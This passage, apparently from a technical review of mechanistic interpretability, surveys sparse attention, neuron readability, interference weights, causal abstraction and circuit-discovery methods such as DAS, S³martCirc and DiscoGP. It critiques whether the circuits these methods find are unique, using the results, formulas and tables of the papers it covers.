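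outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) · vⱼ

where vⱼ is the value at position j and d is the length of a key. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. Starting from an ordinary trained model, further training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the model's loss at or below a target.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention edges still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
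| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

GPT-2 was trained on passages of 64 tokens, and at that length 0.22% of the connections is fewer than ten per head. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's.

The sparse models also had smaller circuits. Depending on the task, they needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges to reach 90% of the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. On a prompt that requires GPT-2 to copy the next letter of a repeated sequence, the original model needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. The attention patterns of these nine heads are easier to describe, because each token attends to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

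Sparse attention also helps explain why a model attends to a particular token, which attribution graphs leave out. Draye and colleagues trained transcoders on the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 and traced the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. With so few heads, the researchers could trace which features determined each one's attention. Features for "opposite" and "large" mainly determined the keys, and features that respond to the punctuation around the word determined the queries.

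However, the explanation applies to the retrained model. The original GPT-2 spreads the copying task over many more heads, and the nine heads in the sparse version may not do what those heads did. Draye and colleagues take the results as a sign that much of the original attention is redundant, which is plausible given how little the loss rises. The training also leaves the MLPs dense, so researchers still need transcoders or something similar to describe them.

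### The case that ordinary neurons are already readable

The strongest challenge to retraining and factorising comes from researchers who think neurons were already readable. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. (A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative.) Cammarata attributes much apparent polysemanticity to neurons that took on related functions during training. For example, one that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts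 as a single job.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed up with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides each MLP into many small ones called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. To interpret a neuron, the researchers look at which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group these patterns into modes. Most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the others.

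AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions, and inserting the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that was repairable in this test.

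This second test matters more because it measures whether a description contains the information the rest of the model needs. Telling matching text from random text is much easier, and a vague description may be enough to do it. But the 73% figure applies where the neuron is strongly active, and repairing one neuron at a time doesn't show that descriptions of a whole circuit would together reproduce its behaviour.

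The sparsity result depends on the model. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the result comes from one model and leaves out a shared expert that runs on every token. The post measures how many neurons 23 open models need per token, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't use experts, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons matters more than the share to someone trying to read a circuit, and the largest model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest because it has so many more in total.

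The choice of text may matter too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions hold on nonsense, jailbreaks or new patterns introduced in the prompt. Unexpected behaviour on unusual inputs is one of the main reasons to study a model's internals, so tests on ordinary text could make neurons seem easier to explain than they are on those inputs.

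Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest why neurons may have seemed less readable than they are. Earlier work mostly described what makes a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap look at what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". A neuron can therefore look polysemantic from its inputs and still have a simple effect. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

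### Interference weights

Readable nodes are of limited use if the connections between them are misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), by Turner, Wu and Batson of the AI company Anthropic, demonstrates this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers rewrote the model in terms of its tokens, positions, transcoder features and possible outputs, which are fairly easy to name. They calculated each unit's direct effect on every other unit, which they call a virtual weight. The model has about 331 million virtual weights, but it can't set them independently because they all pass through a residual stream with only 256 channels. As a result, a useful connection between two units can create unwanted connections between others.

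The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for instance, in which the token "E" follows "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, the prediction gets worse. Turner and colleagues call weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour interference weights. A researcher who read the circuit off the largest weights would mistake this one for one of the model's main rules about "IN".

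To identify such weights, Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each one:

effectiveness = ½ · E[Var_p(a)]

helpfulness = E[loss without the weight] − E[loss with it]

Here a is the list of amounts the weight adds to each possible output's logit, p is the list of the model's probabilities for those outputs, and E is an average over the training text. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the predictions, and helpfulness measures whether the change improves them.

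If a weight adds a to the logit of a single token with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)a². Suppose one weight adds 3 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001, and another adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3. The first has an effectiveness of about 0.00045 and the second 0.105, so the smaller weight is over 200 times more effective. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is likewise large but ineffective, because other parts of the model make "utions" very unlikely.

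The size of a weight is sometimes a good guide to its effect. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the tokens that make up Chinese characters. However, a feature for the ends of European words has its largest weights to Arabic script, and these connections are ineffective or harmful. When weights are ranked by effectiveness, those at the top are mostly helpful, but further down helpful and harmful ones are mixed together.

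Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% number about 50 million, some 17 times as many as the model's parameters. Nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample helped on average. Interference is therefore only part of the difficulty, because even without it, a one-layer model would have far too many useful connections for anyone to read.

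The same problem could affect neurons and the units of Sparse Weight Decomposition, because they also pass information through the residual stream. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference in other methods that split a model's weights into components. The finding limits what a list of good descriptions can explain, though it doesn't contradict the evidence that individual neurons are describable. Goodfire's researchers avoid some of the difficulty by studying which connections matter on actual text, but they need data to find the circuit.

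Another option is to make the connections sparse during training. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes features that are either connected or not, so a researcher needs no threshold to decide which edges to draw, though the implementation uses a lot of memory. Weight-sparse transformers have the same advantage. But Turner and colleagues warn that pushing a model's weights towards sparsity is different from preserving what the model does. They suspect that better units would leave far fewer useful connections, since the same model can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. They have not found such units, even for a model with one layer.

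## The view that location and function must be found together

Readable units would make a circuit easier to explain after a search has found it, but some researchers think the search itself should take function into account. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *S³martCirc* that a component matters because of the function it performs, and that its function depends on what it contributes to the task. If they are right, scoring components only by the damage their removal does is the wrong way to search. In the invented quotation example, a researcher looking for where the model stores the type of the opening mark would have needed prompts that separate it from the latest mark.

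There are two ways to act on this argument. Function-first methods start with a hypothesis about what the network computes, then look for where it does so. Joint methods, such as S³martCirc, adjust location and function together during the search.

### Starting from a written algorithm

A function-first study begins with a high-level causal model, which is a small algorithm written as named variables with a rule for computing each one. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues use the method taught in schools. If X₁₀ and X₁ are the digits of the first number and Y₁₀ and Y₁ those of the second, then

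carry = 1 if X₁ + Y₁ ≥ 10, otherwise 0

last digit = (X₁ + Y₁) mod 10

leading part = X₁₀ + Y₁₀ + carry

A language model might add correctly in some other way. To test whether a location in the network holds the carry, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the model on one prompt, the source, and record the activation at that location. Then they run it on a second prompt, the base, and substitute the recorded activation. This is a form of patching, but researchers can use the algorithm to predict exactly what the new answer should be.

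If the base is 12 + 9 and the source is 15 + 2, the base has a carry of 1 and the source has a carry of 0. Setting the base's carry to 0 in the algorithm leaves the last digit at 1 and reduces the tens digit from 2 to 1. If the location holds the carry, the model should therefore answer 11 instead of 21. Neither prompt would normally produce this answer.

One pair of prompts isn't enough, because a location that holds the tens digit of the answer would also give 11. A second source prompt, 45 + 2, distinguishes the two possibilities.

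| What the location holds | Answer to 12 + 9 with source 15 + 2 | Answer to 12 + 9 with source 45 + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry | 11 | 11 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 11 | 41 |
| The last digit of the answer | 27 | 27 |
| The whole answer | 17 | 47 |
| Nothing relevant | 21 | 21 |

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two always correspond. Changing the network and translating the result into the algorithm's variables must give the same outcome as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory. In practice, researchers test a limited set of interventions and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a variable V and a location L,

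IIA = share of pairs (b, s) for which N(b, with L taken from s) = H(b, with V taken from s)

where N is the network's answer, H is the algorithm's answer, b is the base and s is the source. An IIA of 100% means that the network changed its answer as predicted on every pair tested.

### Variables spread over many channels

A network need not store a variable in a few channels of its own. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for directions in the activations. If h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, the intervention replaces h_b with

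h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b)

where the rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. This takes the part of the activation that lies along those directions from the source and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose the base activation is (3, 1), the source activation is (1, 5), and the single direction is (1, 1)/√2. The result is (4, 2), whose sum of 6 comes from the source and whose difference of 2 comes from the base.

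Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to make the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The researcher chooses how many directions to use. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca, learns that number too.

### Results from MIB's causal-variable track

MIB, the benchmark whose circuit track compares search methods, also has a track for locating variables. Entrants submit a location in a model and a way of dividing the activation there into features, and the organisers measure IIA on most tasks. They leave out prompts that the model answers wrongly.

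Many of the tests are designed to separate variables that usually go together. In a multiple-choice question, a model might work out the position of the right answer and then look up the letter at that position. Suppose the base has choices A to D and the source has choices Q to T, with Q correct. Transferring the position should make the model answer A, while transferring the letter should make it answer Q.

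These are the best results for any layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

| Variable | DAS | Selected channels | Selected sparse autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice, colour questions | 93% | 66% | 66% | 69% |
| Position of the right choice, science questions | 84% | 82% | 67% | 72% |
| Continent a city is in | 77% | 69% | 73% | 61% |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 66% | 64% | 60% | 46% |

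DAS usually did best, which is unsurprising because only DAS uses the algorithm's predictions to build its features. Sparse autoencoder features generally did no better than ordinary channels, even though they are supposed to be more readable. This counts against the view that readable units should come first, since features that people can label don't necessarily hold a task's variables.

The carry was hard to find. Mueller and colleagues describe the Llama results as faint signs of success and the Gemma-2 results as no better than chance. These results don't show whether the models compute no carry at all or store it in a form that these methods cannot detect.

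The track also added detail to the indirect-object circuit, whose S-inhibition heads carry a position signal and an identity signal. When Mueller and colleagues assigned each signal to whole heads, the best match placed position in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and identity in head 8.10, a difference that the single label "S-inhibition" had obscured. DAS separated the signals somewhat better by using directions within the heads.

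### Circuit probing

DAS needs an algorithm that predicts the answer after each intervention. Nobody can write one for language modelling as a whole, but a researcher may suspect that a model tracks a particular variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduces a method that needs only this one variable.

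Circuit probing searches for a circuit inside a single attention block or MLP. It freezes the model's weights and learns a mask that keeps some of the block's neurons and removes the rest. The training loss favors masks that make the block's outputs similar when two inputs have the same value of the variable and different when the values differ. A penalty on the number of neurons keeps the circuit small. When the variable is grammatical number, for example, a successful search finds a circuit whose outputs are similar for all singular subjects and different for plural ones, which also resemble each other. Lepori and colleagues check this with a classifier given one example of each value, and then ablate the circuit in the full model.

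The first test of circuit probing used a one-layer transformer trained to compute a² − b² modulo 113. The network could square both numbers and subtract, or multiply a + b by a − b. Circuit probing found a² and −b² in the attention block but neither a + b nor a − b, so the network appears to square the numbers first. Distributed alignment search (DAS) gave the same result.

A second network had two tasks that shared one intermediate variable, while each also had a variable of its own.

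| Circuit removed | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variable, found on task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Task 1's own variable | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Task 2's own variable | 48% | 4.8% |

The damage mostly follows the hypothesised structure, but removing one task's variable still greatly harms performance on the other task, so the two circuits are only partly separate.

Circuit probing is also less likely to find variables that the model doesn't use than an ordinary probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's activations. In a network that computes a² + b, b² plays no part. Ordinary probes recovered b² with 100% accuracy, because it can be calculated from b. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, where chance was 50%. However, ablating the supposed b² circuit destroyed the network's performance, so damage from ablation doesn't by itself show that a circuit computes the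 hypothesised variable.

In the attention block of layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, Lepori and colleagues found circuits for whether a subject is singular or plural, and for whether the noun that a word like "themselves" refers to is singular or plural. Ablating these circuits made the model worse at choosing the grammatical word, including in sentences with an extra distracting noun, but ablating equally large random sets of neurons did not. In GPT-2 Medium, they found no circuit for subject–verb agreement. They warn that failing to find a circuit doesn't prove a real model lacks the computation. Their method also cannot replace one value of a variable with another, as an interchange intervention does.

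### S³martCirc: learning importance and role together

Zheng and colleagues drop the task-specific hypothesis and use two general roles. A passthrough node passes information on with little change, while a functional node transforms it. For every attention head and MLP neuron, S³martCirc learns three numbers that should sum to 1: c_u for unimportant, c_p for passthrough and c_f for functional. A node belongs to the circuit if c_p + c_f is greater than c_u.

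The discovery stage masks the unimportant nodes and minimises

α · D(full‖masked) − (1 − α) · log P_masked(y)

where D is again the KL divergence, y is the right answer and α sets the balance. This is close to earlier mask-based searches, apart from the explicit reward for correct answers.

The classification stage measures how a node changes the similarities between tokens. If X holds the node's input for every token and Y its output, then

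FI = ‖Sim(X) − Sim(Y)‖ / ‖Sim(X)‖

where Sim is the table of cosine similarities between different tokens and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If two tokens have a similarity of 0.5 before the node and 0.4 after it, FI is 0.2. If the similarity becomes −0.5, FI is 2. The second loss is

−Σ (c_f · FI + c_p / FI)

summed over the nodes currently in the circuit. It favours the functional role when FI is above 1 and the passthrough role when FI is below 1. After a warm-up with discovery alone, training alternates between the stages, and a further penalty keeps the circuit small.

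Both terms of the second loss also reward keeping a node in the circuit, most strongly when its FI is very high or very low. Function therefore influences the search, but only through FI, which has little to do with the task.

FI is also a questionable measure of function. A head that copies every token's information to the next position would count as passthrough by definition, yet it shifts the whole similarity table and can have a high FI. An MLP neuron outputs a single number at each token, so the cosine similarity between two nonzero outputs is always 1 or −1. FI therefore depends on the signs of the outputs and ignores their sizes.

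### S³martCirc against two-stage searches

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B on indirect-object identification and on completing three-letter acronyms. The strongest baseline was activation patching, which measures the effect of each node separately. The percentages are the drops in accuracy when the researchers ablated the circuit, averaged over three runs except where noted.

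| Model and task | Activation patching | S³martCirc |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, acronyms | 35 nodes, 55% | 60 nodes, 98% |
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 39 nodes, 71% | 76 nodes, 96% |
| Llama, acronyms | No connected circuit | 47 nodes, 57% |
| Llama, indirect objects | 13 nodes, 59% | 35 nodes, 69% |
| Qwen, acronyms | 32 nodes, 100% (one run) | 12 nodes, 100% |
| Qwen, indirect objects | 12 nodes, 33% (one run) | 16 nodes, 100% |

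The Qwen results are the most impressive, because the circuits are small and removing them stops the behaviour completely. The search took 16 minutes on acronyms, compared with 47 hours for activation patching. The advantage is less clear on GPT-2, where S³martCirc's circuits were nearly twice as large. On Llama's indirect-object task, both averages had a standard deviation of about 42 percentage points, so the difference between them means little.

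The other two-stage methods never reduced accuracy by more than 13%. A version of Edge Pruning adapted to nodes scored 0% everywhere, as did the randomly chosen circuits. Edge Pruning worked well in its original form, so the 0% scores may be due more to the adaptation than to searching without roles.

These scores measure only necessity. Zheng and colleagues report neither how well the circuits perform alone nor how much their removal damages other tasks. A set of nodes that the model needs for almost everything would also score close to 100%.

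The most relevant comparison for the joint view changes the order of discovery and classification. On GPT-2's acronym task, the accuracy drop was 98% with the joint method, 4% when discovery finished before classification, and 42% when classification came first. On the indirect-object task, classifying first gave a drop of 88%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that importance and role need to inform each other. But alternating between two losses could help for reasons unrelated to function, and they report no control that shuffles the FI values among the nodes. They also list 60 epochs of training and 60 of warm-up for the acronym task. If the training total includes the warm-up, the roles had no influence on the 98% result, though a misprint seems more likely.

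Even if joint training improves the search, it does little to explain what the heads do. S³martCirc recovered four of the eight heads in a known acronym circuit. It labelled head 8.11 passthrough and head 10.10 functional, although earlier researchers had found that both can either pass on letter information or promote the letter to be predicted. Zheng and colleagues say that the labels reflect each head's dominant contribution and that the two roles are deliberately coarse. Two labels cannot distinguish the seven roles that Wang and colleagues describe in the indirect-object circuit.

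### The risk of finding only the hypothesis

The main objection to function-first methods is that a search guided by a hypothesis may overlook a mechanism that nobody thought of, or fit the proposed mechanism to a network that doesn't use it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how serious the second problem can be. DAS looks for directions, so its map from activations to variables is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any map. They prove that if non-linear maps are allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. Roughly, if a network's activations still identify the prompt and can produce every possible answer, a complicated enough map can itself carry out the algorithm.

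They also trained such maps on language models from the Pythia family. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names in an indirect-object sentence. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task. The algorithm also fitted the two smallest trained models, which could not do it either.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' tests, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability during training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no one had yet found a variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks contain such variables. But a search restricted to linear maps would miss non-linear variables, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the carry could be one.

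Linear maps can also give misleading results. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and compared several hypotheses at every layer. In the first four layers, they could locate each of the three numbers separately, so the model had apparently not added them yet. Yet the hypothesis that a layer holds the total had an IIA of 100% from the first layer on. The 256 directions can carry all three numbers, and transferring all three changes the answer just as transferring their total would. So the high score is informative only when compared with the scores of rival hypotheses.

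Testing on new material is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear maps no longer fitted the algorithm well, which suggests the maps had learned facts about particular names. Researchers can apply the same check to any claimed location, although it cannot reveal a mechanism they never proposed.

### Using failures to improve the hypothesis

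Failed interventions can point to such a mechanism. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) build a graph of prompts, connecting two prompts if interchange interventions between them work in both directions. They then look for groups in which nearly all pairs are connected. Properties shared by the prompts in a group can show what the hypothesis leaves out.

They tested this on a GPT-2 model trained to evaluate (A and B) or C, starting with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer. One location in layer 7 had an IIA of about 78%. The prompts there split by whether "A and B" was true, which suggested that the model computes "A and B" as a separate step. Repeating the procedure on that step revealed A. The result also ruled out (A or C) and (B or C), a formula that gives the same outputs.

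Li and colleagues examined how Gemma-2 2B retrieves one of ten entities listed in a prompt. The hypothesis that it uses the entity's position worked near the start and end of the list but failed in the middle. The graph showed where the hypothesis failed but gave no indication of what the model does there instead. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an initial task and hypothesis, and that they mostly tested single-variable hypotheses.

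Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to do without an initial hypothesis. They assume that many low-level variables influence one another through a few hidden factors. For example, if each of 100 early neurons affects each of 100 later ones, the full graph has 10,000 edges, but 200 are enough if all the influence passes through one factor. They prove that such factors form a causal abstraction and give conditions under which data can identify them. One condition is that every factor has some inputs that affect no other factor and some outputs that no other factor affects.

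Saulus and colleagues tested the theory on simulated systems with known factors and examined a network trained on arithmetic. Real language models may not satisfy the theory's assumptions. The learned factors are also unlabeled, so a person would still have to work out what each one represents, such as the carry.

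## Whether an extracted circuit is the only one that fits

In both extraction-first and function-first methods, researchers accept an answer once it passes a test, such as a high sufficiency score or a high interchange intervention accuracy. If several answers pass the same test, passing it doesn't show which mechanism the model uses.

Non-uniqueness is most serious for the extraction-first view, because someone who spends days explaining a circuit needs to know that a second run of the search would return the same one. Searching from coarse groups to fine features doesn't avoid the problem, and neither do readable units, since a person could write clear descriptions of two different circuits that both fit. Supporters of finding location and function together can argue that function should decide between the circuits, but several functional hypotheses can also fit the same network.

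When several circuits pass the same test, why they differ matters more than how many there are. The model may do the task in two ways at once, or in different ways on different prompts. The search may have added different unnecessary edges to the same core. Or one circuit may work only when the rest of the model is switched off.

### Two circuits for the indirect-object task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue against the assumption that each ability of a language model has a unique or nearly unique mechanism. They search for circuits with a method based on DiscoGP, which learns a mask over edges much as Edge Pruning does. DiscoGP sets removed edges to zero instead of patching them, so a circuit has to do the task without any input from the rest of the model.

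After finding one circuit, they run the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The loss is

fidelity + λ_s · sparsity + λ_c · completeness + λ_o · overlap

overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e of the earlier circuits

where l_e is the trained score of edge e, σ(l_e) is roughly the probability that the search keeps it, and |E| is the number of edges in the graph. The completeness term favours circuits whose removal stops the model from doing the task.

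In GPT-2 Small, this produced circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit had an accuracy above 91%.

Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. If both circuits were random selections from the graph's 32,491 edges, the expected number of shared edges would be

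1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46

or 1.9% of the edges in either. Random selections of this size would rarely share more than about 65, so 96 is well above chance, even though the search penalised sharing. Without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%. The circuits also use many of the same heads and MLPs. The overlap in nodes is 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes. A and B thus differ mainly in how they connect the components.

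### Whether A and B are separate mechanisms

Chen and colleagues believe the circuits they found are all active while the model runs normally, unlike the backup name movers, which take over only after ablation.

The paper's own removal test counts against the idea that B is a separate mechanism that could do the task by itself. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, so if B were such a mechanism, the model should still have done well. Instead, its accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names.

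One possible explanation is that the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, which would then be two versions of one mechanism. Another is that B works only when everything else is zero, and fails alongside the remaining 30,000 or so edges. Restoring only the shared edges after removing A would help distinguish these explanations. Neither explanation supports treating A and B as independent mechanisms in the running model.

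### Twenty circuits and a chain of three edges

Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times, and the resulting circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

However, 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Chen and colleagues also intersected independently found circuits, which left 11 edges that scored more than 90% with everything else set to zero. So the circuits may differ mostly in edges that add little accuracy.

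A search within the 11-edge core found a chain of three edges that scored 86.7%. The chain runs from the input embeddings to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output.

Head 10.7 is a surprising choice because it is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to and normally work against the right answer. The chain has no edges into the head's queries or keys, so the head should attend equally to every token. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it would then lower the score of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice. This would favor the right answer, "Mary", by counting names, without the S-inhibition heads or the ordinary name movers. If so, the search has combined the model's parts into a solution that the model doesn't normally use.

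Chen and colleagues then tested whether the three edges were necessary. Removing the edges from the circuits already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But when the researchers divided the prompts by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each half without the three edges.

This division makes the task much easier. In one half the right answer is always the first name in the sentence, and in the other it is always the second. A circuit could copy the name in a fixed position without detecting which name is repeated, so the result doesn't show that the original task can be done without the three edges.

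The effects of removing these edges from the full model are also hard to interpret. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or more after removing any one edge but fell to about 31% after removing any two. Removing one edge should already break a chain, so removing a second should do little more damage along that path.

### How the search affects the overlap

Chen and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment with other search methods. They varied the random seed or, for ACDC, the order in which it tests heads within a layer. The first two rows below each summarise 20 runs.

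| Search | Removed edges | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | Zero | 929 | 11 | 99.6% |
| DiscoGP without penalty | Zero | 987 | 20 | 99.95% |
| Edge Pruning, trained on the right answer | Patched | 320 | 35 | 98.7% |
| Edge Pruning, trained to match the model's predictions | Patched | 499 | 226 | 97.0% |
| ACDC | Patched | 353 | 174 | 90.8% |
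| ACDC | Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 87.5% |

The two Edge Pruning rows differ only in the training objective. Nearly half of an average circuit's edges appear in all the circuits when they are trained to reproduce the model's predictions for every possible next token, compared with about a tenth when they are trained only to get the answer right. ACDC's circuits also share a larger proportion of their edges when it patches edges than when it sets them to zero.

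Chen and colleagues suggest that requiring a circuit to match all the model's predictions forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task, which makes the circuits look more stable than they are. This may explain some of the difference. But a circuit that outputs the right name while getting the model's other predictions wrong is weaker evidence about how the model works. Much of the non-uniqueness comes from searches that test only for the right answer.

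A useful control would be to run the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights. If it still found small circuits with high accuracy, much of that accuracy would come from training the mask. Drori's nonsense task comes close to such a control, because pruning found a circuit for a behaviour we wouldn't expect the model to have learned. Comparing a circuit with random subgraphs of the same size doesn't rule out this effect of mask training, because the random subgraphs aren't optimised for the task.

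### The counting argument for non-uniqueness

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They assume that removing edges has an approximately linear effect on the output, so that each edge e has a list of effects s_e, with one entry for every output value on every prompt. The effect of a circuit C is then

S(C) = Σ s_e, summed over the edges in C

They divide the space of possible effects into cells of width δ. If B is the largest effect of any edge and D is the number of entries in each list, circuits with s edges fall into at most

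K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

cells. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell and have nearly the same effect. With enough circuits per cell, two of them must also have few edges in common. Finally, if the top prediction leads by a margin γ, a change of less than γ/2 in each output value cannot alter it.

For example, there are 184,756 possible circuits with 10 edges chosen out of 20. If one prompt gives 1,000 cells, some cell must contain at least 185 circuits. Two prompts give a million cells, which is more than the number of circuits, so no two circuits have to share a cell.

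The same happens with GPT-2 Small. In the proof, it has 156 edges, one for each head and each MLP, so there are at most 2^156 circuits. Even with only two cells per prompt, 156 prompts would give 2^156 cells. A finer graph has more possible circuits and would raise the limit, but the guarantee still weakens with every prompt.

The proof also shows only that two circuits agree, and both could still be wrong. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the outputs of pruned circuits stay close to those of the full model, which is much of what they need to prove. The theorem plausibly explains how redundancy could arise, but it doesn't establish that GPT-2 contains many separate mechanisms for one task.

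### Every explanation of a very small network

It is possible to list every circuit in a tiny network, though not in GPT-2. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit by itself, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

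They also tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if a researcher treats activations above 0.3 as 1, but AND if the threshold is 0.7. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, giving 45,543 explanations in all.

Starting from the algorithm did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates, and searched for neurons that carried the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

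As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These results show that common criteria can fail to pick out one explanation, but the raw counts make the explanations look more different than they are. In the invented example, OR and AND both simplify the behavior of a neuron that counts how many inputs are 1, and a description with three values would fit better than either. XOR also has only four input combinations, so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail.

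A language model has to use the same components for many tasks, which might leave fewer circuits that fit any one task. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates together, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates increased, but only up to about four gates. But they also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

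They see no easy way to choose among the explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit would mean rejecting a completely different explanation because it has one extra node. They suggest either requiring several kinds of evidence or accepting competing explanations if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it.

### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports a less radical conclusion about language models. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for a word-copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model should then repeat the target.

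The researchers drew the words from four bands by how common they were in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times in each condition, with newly sampled words each time. The circuits seemed to depend on the band. For instance, circuits for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model.

Most of the variation was noise from resampling. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands. Only 1–2% of the edges specific to one band appeared in all three of that band's circuits.

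To test whether these edges did anything specific, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. They then calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A value near 1 means the extra edges help equally everywhere. The averages for the five models ranged from 81% to 97%. Edges shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign that the model processes rare and common words differently.

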